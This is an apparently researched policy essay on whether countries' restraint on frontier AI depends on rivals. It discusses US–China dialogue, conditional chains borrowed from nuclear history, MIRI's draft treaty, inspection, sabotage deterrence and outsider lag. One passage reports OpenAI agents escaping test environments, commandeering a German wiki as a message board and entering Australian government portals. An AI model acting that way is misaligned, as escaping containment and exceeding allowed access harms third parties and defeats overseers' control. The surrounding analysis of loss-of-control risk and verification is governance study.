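*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes how industry support for pacing could become government policy. The companies would first have to define pacing, which they could do by what models can do, by how much compute goes into research, or by how they divide resources between building new models and running existing ones. They would then need a way to check compliance. After that, the government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation, bind any company that refused, and eventually extend the arrangement to other countries.

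In September President Trump showed no interest in pacing, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Some also argued that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed with Amodei, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), but not every frontier developer did. Leicht warned that the risk would be almost as great if even one major developer refused to slow down.

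Anthropic's condition therefore depends on governments that are waiting for each other. Chinese laboratories would probably stop only if Beijing made them, and Beijing would want American laboratories to stop too. Only Washington can make all the American laboratories stop, and it objects that China might get ahead. Even if Anthropic's commitment is sincere, the company might never have to act on it, because the condition might never be met.

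The US government can hold back an American company. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. The suspension was unrelated to restraint by China, but it shows that a president who wanted to offer Beijing a pause could probably get American companies to comply. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, and the main difficulty is getting both governments to want it.

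### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and their governments planned follow-up talks on AI for September. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty but urged the two sides to use the talks to discuss loss of control over AI models and ways to moderate the speed of development.

Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Late the next day, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. (Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the term is much broader here than in the draft treaty on superintelligence.) Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear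 which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. These objections matter for a chain of several states because they suggest that Washington would rather deal with Beijing alone than with a conference at which India or Russia could set terms.

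On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to keep competing while they worked together to reduce risks. The plan did not commit either side to slowing down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. A week after Bessent's remarks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

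Trump and Xi agreed on a rule for military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of the rule that Bessent gave the next day. In one, humans would take part in any military decision made with AI. In the other, AI could not act autonomously in major military actions, which could still permit autonomy in minor ones. Both versions go further than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

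The Shenzhen rule restricts how armies use AI but does not limit how capable the AI may become. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Public accounts of the year's meetings mention no discussion of a limit on development, and no third country has a role in the dialogue or the incident channel. Neither president seems to have insisted that Russia or India accept the military rule first, but the rule requires them to give up so little that this is weak evidence of what they would insist on before accepting a real limit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

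### Why Beijing distrusts a slowdown

Within two days, China rejected the September calls to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. He was replying to a question about Amodei's essay, which also called for continued limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

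The suspicion that a slowdown is meant to protect an American lead has some basis in what its supporters have written. Amodei's essay lists preserving that lead among the merits of coordinated pacing. In an earlier paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged democracies to lock in their advantage by tightening controls on compute and hindering Chinese efforts to learn from American models. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai saw much the same plan, centred on a coalition of the United States and its allies, in a policy essay by Amodei. The university also noted that Anthropic's proposal for a pause came with strict limitations.

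Under Amodei's rule, the United States could use up its whole lead in models before it needed anything from China, so the two countries' models might be equally advanced when a joint slowdown began. But China would still have far fewer chips, and American export controls would keep it that way, so the United States could pull ahead again once the slowdown ended. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, which probably made the offer less attractive to China.

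China objects to American terms, and its objection may not be permanent. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. But China has not said that it would slow down if the United States did, or on what terms, whereas Huang Hua named a percentage in 1982.

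China could also respond to an American lead without trying to match it. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could. This fear could make a large lead less safe for the United States than a small one.

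### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead over China appears small in model capability and large in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US is a few months ahead in AI research and has about nine times as much compute. Epoch AI's May 2025 figures for each country's share of compute implied a ratio of about five to one, though the two estimates may not count the same things. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

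A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but its research does not speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one and could do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives about twice the speed. By this estimate, an American laboratory could cut its research compute to less than a third and still match its Chinese rival.

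Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down because it would keep its advantage in compute. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China to run AI for businesses and the armed forces. If four American laboratories each matched that amount, instead of the country matching it once, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

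If Parrack is right, American restraint depends less on Chinese restraint than Washington suggests, at least for a modest slowdown. But this assumes that China could not steal American models or methods, that export controls would hold, and that China would not pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. Parrack acknowledges that the American lead means little if a foreign government can quickly steal the results, and that American laboratories are not on course to prevent such theft.

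Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. The best American chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. China has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the United States will lose much of its influence over how fast China can develop AI.

Bauschard argues that a condition about who is "ahead" also needs a way to measure the lead. The United States could have the best model while China used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Each government could then sincerely believe that the other was ahead and should be the one to hold back.

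The rest of the world is much further behind. It accounted for about a tenth of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer is perhaps a couple of years behind.

### India and Pakistan

India has not said that it would limit frontier AI if China did, but it has said a good deal about access to AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired, he argued that governing AI also meant making it available to everyone, especially in poorer countries that lack compute, talent and money. India hosted the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026, and made wider access one of its main themes.

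China's progress influences Indian policy. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a cheap and powerful model in January 2025. Ten days later India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would build its own, and compared the number of chips available in India with the number DeepSeek had used. A year later the Indian company Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's model.

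This shows that India reacts to Chinese advances, but not that a Chinese pause would lead to an Indian one. Vaishnaw wanted India to have its own models that worked in Indian languages, and India would still want those if Chinese laboratories closed. India is also too far behind for the question to be urgent. By the end of 2025 its government was offering researchers and companies subsidised use of about 38,000 chips. Even if all of these were high-end, they would be about 0.2 per cent of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total.

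In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let the United States and 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, while capping purchases by most other countries, including India. Indian industry groups complained, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. India would probably also object to a treaty that let the United States and China keep their existing models and barred others from reaching the same level, since it has objected since 1968 that the NPT divides countries into haves and have-nots. No Indian government has yet had to respond to such a proposal for AI, so this is a forecast from India's record on nuclear weapons and its statements on access.

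Pakistan has no developer near the frontier and has not made its restraint on AI depend on India's. Its 2025 national AI policy is mainly about training people and spreading the use of AI. The closest parallel to the nuclear link concerns autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on them, in 2013, while India voted against a UN resolution on them in 2023. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, complained to the UN Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another, a reference to the fighting with India that May. Pakistan clearly watches India's military AI, but these weapons do not need a frontier model, so Pakistan could worry about them just as much under a treaty that stopped all large training runs.

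### Russia, the Gulf and the American allies

Russia's role may be the largest difference between nuclear restraint and AI restraint. American nuclear restraint depends on Russia, but American politicians who reject an AI moratorium talk about China. Amodei called China the autocratic country with "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Russia has language models from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the technology company Yandex, but sanctions limit its supply of chips.

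President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that a monopoly would be undesirable. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Neither leader said in these remarks what he would do if everyone else stopped. Russia has also voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so it may resist limits on military AI even if its rivals accept them.

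The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia matter mainly as sites for data centres. Abu Dhabi is building a campus with American partners that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to a company in each country. Neither government has made a limit on AI conditional on what a rival does. But an American pause would be incomplete if these data centres kept running, and Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's November restrictions also covered such rentals. Because the Gulf states depend on American chips, Washington can probably impose conditions on them without offering much in return.

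Israel has skilled researchers and a strong technology industry but no frontier AI developer. It has not said that it would make its own restraint on AI depend on a rival's. Egypt already links its position on chemical weapons to Israel's nuclear arsenal, so Israel's neighbours might one day set a similar condition for AI, though this is speculation.

South Korea, Japan and the European Union have passed AI laws that apply whatever other countries do. South Korea's took effect in January 2026 and puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks. Japan's 2025 law mostly encourages development and sets no penalties. These laws show that governments will regulate AI without waiting for their rivals, but they do not stop anyone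 from building a more capable model. By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

Europe could still affect restraint elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a halt that relied on limiting chips would need Dutch cooperation.

Some of these countries may have more reason to set conditions for the United States than for China. Parrack lists several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. The agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in New South Wales. Germany and Australia might ask for American restraint because they fear shared harm. As friends of the United States, they would not ask for it out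 of fear of relative gains.

As of December 2026 the links look like this:

| Who is waiting | For whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every developer at or near the frontier | Stated expectation, if others verifiably stop |
| US government | China | Officials' reason for refusing a moratorium; no promise to stop if China does |
| China | United States | Inference from its complaints about being held back |
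| India | China | Inference from rivalry and India's reaction to DeepSeek |
| Pakistan | India | Inference from rivalry and complaints about military AI |
| Russia, Gulf states, Israel, Japan, South Korea, EU | Nobody named | No known condition for limiting frontier AI |

No government is known to have made its restraint on frontier AI depend on a third state's. The lower part of the AI chain is therefore based on a guess that India and Pakistan would behave as they did over nuclear weapons, which they might do if AI became as important to their security as those weapons are.

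### How AI links differ from nuclear ones

A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, even though the two overlap, especially in uranium enrichment, and the NPT promises its members assistance with peaceful uses. By contrast, the same AI model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in its security. A state that renounced frontier AI would give up income and medical research along with military power, so it might want to keep building even if every rival stopped. Parrack's version of pacing reduces this loss by capping the compute used for research while companies continue to sell their existing models.

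Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments have controlled nuclear weapons programmes from the start. A government that promises restraint in AI must enforce it on companies with large sums at stake, some of which may lobby against the restraint. But companies can also press a reluctant government to negotiate, as Anthropic and the signatories of the July statement have done, and they have more freedom to campaign for limits on their own products than any weapons laboratory has had.

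AI also gives rival states much less time to react than nuclear weapons did. Ten years passed between China's first nuclear test and India's, and another 24 before Pakistan's. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. At the faster rate, a state that discovered a rival's cheating after six months would face systems able to handle tasks 2.8 times as long as when the cheating began, compared with 1.8 times at the older rate. A government that expects to discover cheating late has a reason to abandon a deal on suspicion alone.

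It might well find out late, because an AI programme has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which seismic stations can detect from far away. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the temptation to cheat quietly is enormous because whoever continues could take the lead. A new model's release reveals something about a country's progress, but companies often use their best models internally first. Accidents can also be revealing. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, but it would be unwise for an agreement to rely on accidents to expose cheating.

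Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may change the structure of the chain. China's nuclear weapons threatened India and gave it nothing, whereas developers in India and Pakistan can use a Chinese company's open-weight model the day it is published. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi released a reasoning model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many countries can therefore stay a modest distance behind the frontier while others do most of the work, but they would all lose that source of progress if the leaders stopped publishing.

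The nuclear chain has several steps partly because a missile threatens only particular countries. A powerful AI system available over the internet could affect every country at once, whoever built it. India, Pakistan, Germany and Australia may therefore all be concerned directly with the two leaders in frontier AI, the United States and China. If so, Pakistan would have little reason to wait for India, and an agreement between the United States and China would meet most of the conditions that other states might set.

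## Whether an AI agreement must include every capable state

An agreement between the United States and China might satisfy most other governments and still fail, because those governments would remain free to build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a halt must eventually cover every country but could start with two. Most other proposals deal with the United States and China and mention other countries only in passing.

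### The danger of leaving anyone out

The NPT has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure, because they expect a single uncontrolled system to threaten everyone. They compare the danger to a mass nuclear exchange.

The value of partial coverage depends on how bad an accident would be. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance per year of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent a year, and it falls to about 10 per cent if eight stop development. That would be a great improvement if the accident resembled the botnet Amodei fears, which would be very expensive but survivable. If the accident would kill everyone, 10 per cent a year would still be intolerable, because it compounds to about 64 per cent over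 ten years.

The two developers that carry on may also be the least careful. In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI concedes that under partial adoption the most responsible countries slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. Researchers can also move to countries outside the agreement, and members can secretly send forbidden work there. Companies in those countries avoid the cost of compliance, so they can undercut members' companies, which then lobby their governments to stay out. Monitoring outsiders also costs money, and small countries may hesitate to join if they have to share that cost.

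MIRI still concludes that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", because a coalition that controls the supply of AI chips could keep everyone else from making much progress in AI.

### How the draft agreement handles outsiders

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members and would decide by consensus. The draft therefore starts with the smallest self-supporting group in the AI chain, the two states whose restraint depends on each other.

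The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models, since anyone can download many of them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft allows up to 16 high-end chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a forbidden run. Members would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites.

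Under the draft, members could normally sell AI chips to one another but would refuse sales to outsiders by default. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the Executive Council's consent, because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. These controls could work because so few companies supply the essential parts: TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the two South Korean companies and one American company that dominate specialised memory.

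The coalition would therefore need some places that have no frontier developer. Taiwan is the most awkward case, because China would not accept it as a signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement Taiwan has with the NPT. It is not a party to the treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

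A country that joined could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and get help with its costs. A country that stayed out would lose its supply of chips, and members might ban its AI services. MIRI expects this to persuade most countries with many advanced chips to join, since they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

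If members had credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack the facilities involved. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not have made that commitment and might well retaliate.

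Leaving would be hard, because a member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It could still be targeted afterwards. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for these terms and acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from continuing its weapons programme after leaving the NPT.

MIRI admits that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the danger completely. Outsiders could keep improving chips and training methods, which in the extreme case could cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, though MIRI expects this would take a country with few chips many years. It also admits that members with their own hardware might abandon the agreement and race if they doubted they could stop an outsider in time.

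### Incapacity in place of consent

An AI agreement does not need a promise of restraint from a state that cannot build frontier AI. If the coalition denies India chips, China and the United States can leave India off the list of states whose restraint they require, whether or not India supports the agreement. This makes a deal much easier to start. But while a state that consented may want the agreement to last, one that was denied chips has a strong reason to get them another way, as China's growing chip industry shows.

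India rejected the NPT for dividing states into haves and have-nots, and it would probably object to the draft for the same reason. In some ways the draft divides them more sharply. If India joined, American and Chinese inspectors could block its training runs, but it would have no such power over American ones. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves and would only have to consider other members' suggestions. Surprise inspections need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, which would let the United States and China, but not India, veto inspections of their own sites. If India stayed out, it would lose access to chips and might face sabotage.

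India could ask for a seat on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues leave membership open and expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement suits their interests. But every new seat adds a veto, and they want few vetoes so that the council can respond quickly as the technology changes. As a compromise, India might accept a veto over inspections and training runs on its own territory but none over the worldwide limits.

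Sanctions already restrict Russia's supply of chips, so threatening to cut off that supply would have less force, and Russia might find supervised access to good chips attractive. But Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council and thousands of nuclear warheads. Few governments would bomb a Russian data centre to enforce a treaty that Russia had never signed. Even a covert attack could endanger any remaining nuclear restraint between Russia and the United States. The draft's harshest penalties are therefore most credible against countries too weak to retaliate, and most of those countries are not among the best able to build frontier AI.

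### Plans designed for two countries

Many sceptics expect China to cheat on any agreement. They argue that current tools for checking how a country uses its chips without exposing its secrets are not good enough to catch a government determined to evade them, and that better tools may take years to develop. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that human inspectors could do this checking now. Their plan, written at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, is called whole-lab inspection.

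Under this plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and question employees. Most of the companies already collect this information for their own purposes. To look for secret laboratories, inspectors would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips each country had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

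The obvious objection is that each country would be showing its research to its main rival. Choussat and Khoja answer that each government can already steal most of the other's research. That may be true, but it will not reassure American officials who hope to make theft harder.

The plan barely addresses third countries. Choussat and Khoja think joint inspection alone could allow many years of delay. If the next developer is only a couple of years behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States and China would have to bring other countries into the agreement, or stop them, well before that delay ended. Counting chips at the factory would help by showing where else large numbers of them were going.

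India would also have no inspectors of its own in American or Chinese laboratories, so it would have to rely on what the two governments reported about each other. Those reports might be good enough, since neither government has much reason to cover up the other's cheating unless both decide to cheat together.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building much of the checking into the chips. A small extra processor could prove to other countries what an AI chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. If rival blocs each supplied overlapping parts of the security system, each could trust it without trusting the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust it too, if they did not expect the blocs to collude.

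To test whether such an agreement would last, Aarne and Petrie model a race between two states or blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth *w*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*, and the first state to break the agreement would otherwise win with probability *p*, the agreement is stable when:

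*w* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1

With *w* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 per cent, the agreement holds if *p* is below 0.74, so a state would break it only if it thought its head start gave it nearly a three in four chance of winning. Quick detection should keep the chance well below that. The limit depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If it values winning twice as much as keeping the agreement, the limit falls to 0.56.

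The model assumes that two cooperating states avoid the major dangers, which is doubtful if a third state is racing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the third state causes a catastrophe or comes to dominate the other two while they hold back, and that either could still outrun it by leaving the agreement. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and the limit on *p* falls from 0.74 to 0.59. If that chance is about one in three, the limit falls to 0.5, and a member would leave even if it expected no head start. An outsider can therefore break up a stable agreement even if neither member cheats or changes its mind about the other.

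Chips that enforce the agreement's rules automatically make it harder for a member to leave suddenly, which helps when each member is worried only about the other. But if an outsider is catching up, the same chips would slow both members' response. Aarne and Petrie favour chips that only report violations, because one side can then react quickly when the other cheats. Such chips would also leave both members free to react quickly to an outsider.

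### Deterrence by sabotage

Other sceptics doubt that governments would accept limits on a technology that could decide whether they survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls mutual restraint implausible because armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and says that a treaty without verification would be ineffective.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to keep states from seeking dominance through AI. If one state seemed close to dominating the others, or to losing control of its AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would try. They think this deterrence already exists to some extent, and they compare it to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack first without being destroyed.

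Deterrence doesn't require states to sign an agreement, so it applies to outsiders as well as members. But it protects only states that can find a dangerous project and disable it. The United States and China probably could. Pakistan could not expect to stop an American project, so deterrence would give it little reason to feel safe. As more states gained the ability to sabotage one another, the risk would grow that one of them would mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and start a conflict.

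The two approaches have more in common than they seem to. Choussat and Khoja credit Hendrycks with suggesting the idea behind whole-lab inspection. Little more than a year earlier, he had dismissed a moratorium, partly because nobody could verify it. If inspectors can verify a slowdown, that objection becomes much weaker. His other objection, that armed forces want what a moratorium would ban, remains, because inspectors cannot make either government prefer restraint.

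### Could middle powers go first?

Countries such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and India could also organise before Washington and Beijing agree on anything. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but can still influence how companies use and justify their models, for example because it is a large market.

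A coalition of this kind could agree on limits for AI research and on trade penalties for any country that broke them, including a superpower. The agreement might take effect once its members had a fifth of both the world's population and its economic output, so that no country would have to provoke the United States or China alone. If the coalition attracted enough trading partners, each superpower might come to fear being the last one outside.

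The coalition would have leverage if it included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, because neither superpower can easily replace their chip industries. But cutting supply would take time to hurt, since chips already in data centres would keep working for several years. The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time. Several rely on American troops for defence, and a country that stayed out of the nuclear race partly because of an American security guarantee could be reluctant to challenge the United States over AI. A superpower that expected to reach superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous economic losses to get there first.

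According to the same study, Leicht thinks middle powers' domestic laws never had much effect on frontier development and that trying to influence it with them is now counterproductive. His criticism does not settle the matter, because a coalition that controlled chip supplies would be more powerful than domestic laws.

Forethought, a research group, gives middle powers more modest advice. It suggests they secure access to frontier AI made elsewhere and build the factories, energy supplies and semiconductors that AI will need, without trying to develop frontier models of their own. It also suggests they try to ensure that any future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. Countries that took this advice would be choosing not to become capable outsiders, and that choice would be a sounder basis for an American–Chinese agreement than keeping chips from them.

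### How far behind an outsider must be

A group of states can tolerate an outsider as long as it would take longer to catch up with them than they would need to detect its advance, decide what to do and restart their own programmes. Suppose an outsider would take 18 months to catch up once it began a serious effort. If the members would need 3 months to notice, 2 to decide and 4 to restart, they could respond in 9 months, with 9 months to spare.

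That calculation leaves out the treaty itself. If members must give notice before they withdraw, and can restart only when the notice expires, the notice period adds to their response time. Finke recommends four months, and the MIRI draft requires twelve. Applying the same 3, 2 and 4 months to several cases gives:

| Case | Lag (months) | Response time (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
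| Outsider 18 months behind, no notice period | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Same outsider, four months' notice | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Same outsider, twelve months' notice | 18 | 21 | −3 |
| China outside an American pause, no notice period | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Next developer after the United States and China, no notice period | 24 | 9 | 15 |

Scher and colleagues estimated the lags in the last two rows. If their estimates are roughly right, the United States could not safely leave China out of a full halt, but the two countries could begin without anyone else.

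Finke chose a four-month notice period for leaving the treaty by imagining an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take twelve. Four months' notice would let members leave by the time the quickest outsider had finished building. Of 86 international agreements in a survey that Finke cites, only about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

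Four months is enough only if members see the chips arrive and give notice immediately. If they need three months to detect the chips and two more to decide, the outsider's data centre could be running for five months before members were free to restart. The outsider would still have to train a model, so members might not be too late, but they would have used up most of their margin. Finke acknowledges that reliable monitoring of outsiders' chips would change the calculation.

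The MIRI draft is designed to fail this test. A member that withdrew would have to give up its chips and could not restart within four months, or even twelve. Scher and colleagues want members to stop a racing outsider rather than race it themselves. This makes sense for a government that fears shared harm above all. A government that mainly fears falling behind a rival would want terms closer to Finke's, and might refuse to sign an agreement that left it unable to restart if the coalition failed to stop the outsider. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

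A notice period also gives states in a chain more time to respond. If India's restraint depends on China's and China decides to leave, India learns of it when China gives notice, rather than when India detects a restarted Chinese programme. India can then begin deciding months earlier whether to leave too.

### How the lag wears away

An outsider's lag shrinks as better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that this compute falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an outsider with 1/27 of the compute it needs today would have enough in three years. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection, from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to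 be dangerous.

The threefold rate is uncertain and may be out of date. Ho and colleagues published the estimate in 2024, before AI systems did much of the research at leading laboratories, so progress may now be faster. At a fivefold rate, the same gap would close in about two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

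A pause would probably slow this progress, because outsiders copy much of what they know from the leaders. The coalition could slow it further by restricting research, and it could reduce the outsider's stock of chips by refusing to replace those that wear out. These are illustrative times for an outsider to close a 27-fold gap:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Outsider's own compute | Years to close the gap |
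|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Doubles each year | 1.8 |
| Threefold | Stays the same | 3.0 |
| Threefold | Shrinks by a fifth each year | 3.8 |
| One-and-a-half-fold | Stays the same | 8.1 |
| One-and-a-half-fold | Shrinks by a fifth each year | 18 |

Denying chips to an outsider that would otherwise have doubled its stock every year gains about two years. Halving the threefold rate gains five years even if the outsider keeps all its chips. Controlling research is therefore more valuable, but it is also harder. The draft would forbid members from funding, teaching or publishing work that brings superintelligence closer, and would let inspectors interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They concede that a handful of people with common hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed, and an outsider's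 government might encourage them.

Chip counts can also make an outsider look further behind than it is. If the roughly 38,000 chips that India's government subsidises were all high-end and worked together without losing efficiency, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in a month. India has no frontier model because it still needs experienced researchers, good data and a single well-funded project. Those might take years to assemble, or much less time if researchers who lost their jobs because of a pause were willing to move.

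### Terms that suit a chain

An agreement can begin with the United States and China because each mainly requires the other's restraint and, by the timing test, they have some time before other states matter. They would need the chip-producing countries from the beginning, at least as suppliers who accept the export rules. The first stage that Scher and colleagues suggest is much less demanding than a halt. The two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar systems, and would begin to track chips and share some information.

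Which outsiders matter depends on how high the compute limit is. The high American and Soviet nuclear limits left room for China's arsenal, but a limit of 10²⁴ operations leaves no such room, since India could in principle pass it in a day. Members would not fall behind at once, because they would keep their existing models, many of which took more compute than that, but they could not improve those models much while India caught up. If members could train at today's frontier, fewer outsiders could match them, and governments that fear relative gains might feel safer. However, this would also permit more of the development that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous. Slowing development, as Amodei proposes, would let members keep advancing ahead of outsiders, but it would mean giving up the halt.

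The draft's regular review conferences, three years apart, would be too infrequent to deal with an outsider. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. It would be better to hold a review whenever an outsider acquired enough chips to come within, say, a year of the ceiling. Members could then offer it membership, tighten controls or prepare to restart. An automatic right to exceed the ceiling, like the naval escalator clause, would work badly for AI because each member's increase would add to the danger they all share. The draft's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Finke proposes a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members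 could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. A fixed term would give a worried member a definite date, but an outsider could be well past the ceiling by then.

Offering India access to AI would probably do more than threats to bring it into the agreement. The draft lets large data centres stay where they are and in private hands, so India could have supervised chips on its own territory instead of having to rent them abroad. But the United States and China would still control whether it got new ones. India would have more confidence in the offer if its supply did not depend on the two governments' goodwill. The treaty could, for example, guarantee a minimum number of chips to every member that passed inspection.

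The leading states would also have to reassure others about how they would use the AI they kept. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises, instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or limit who in government may use them. Such promises are hard to believe because a state may behave differently once it is overwhelmingly strong, and a new president may not share the old one's intentions. Patell and Guest think assurance is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain such power, and easier if its rivals are unsure.

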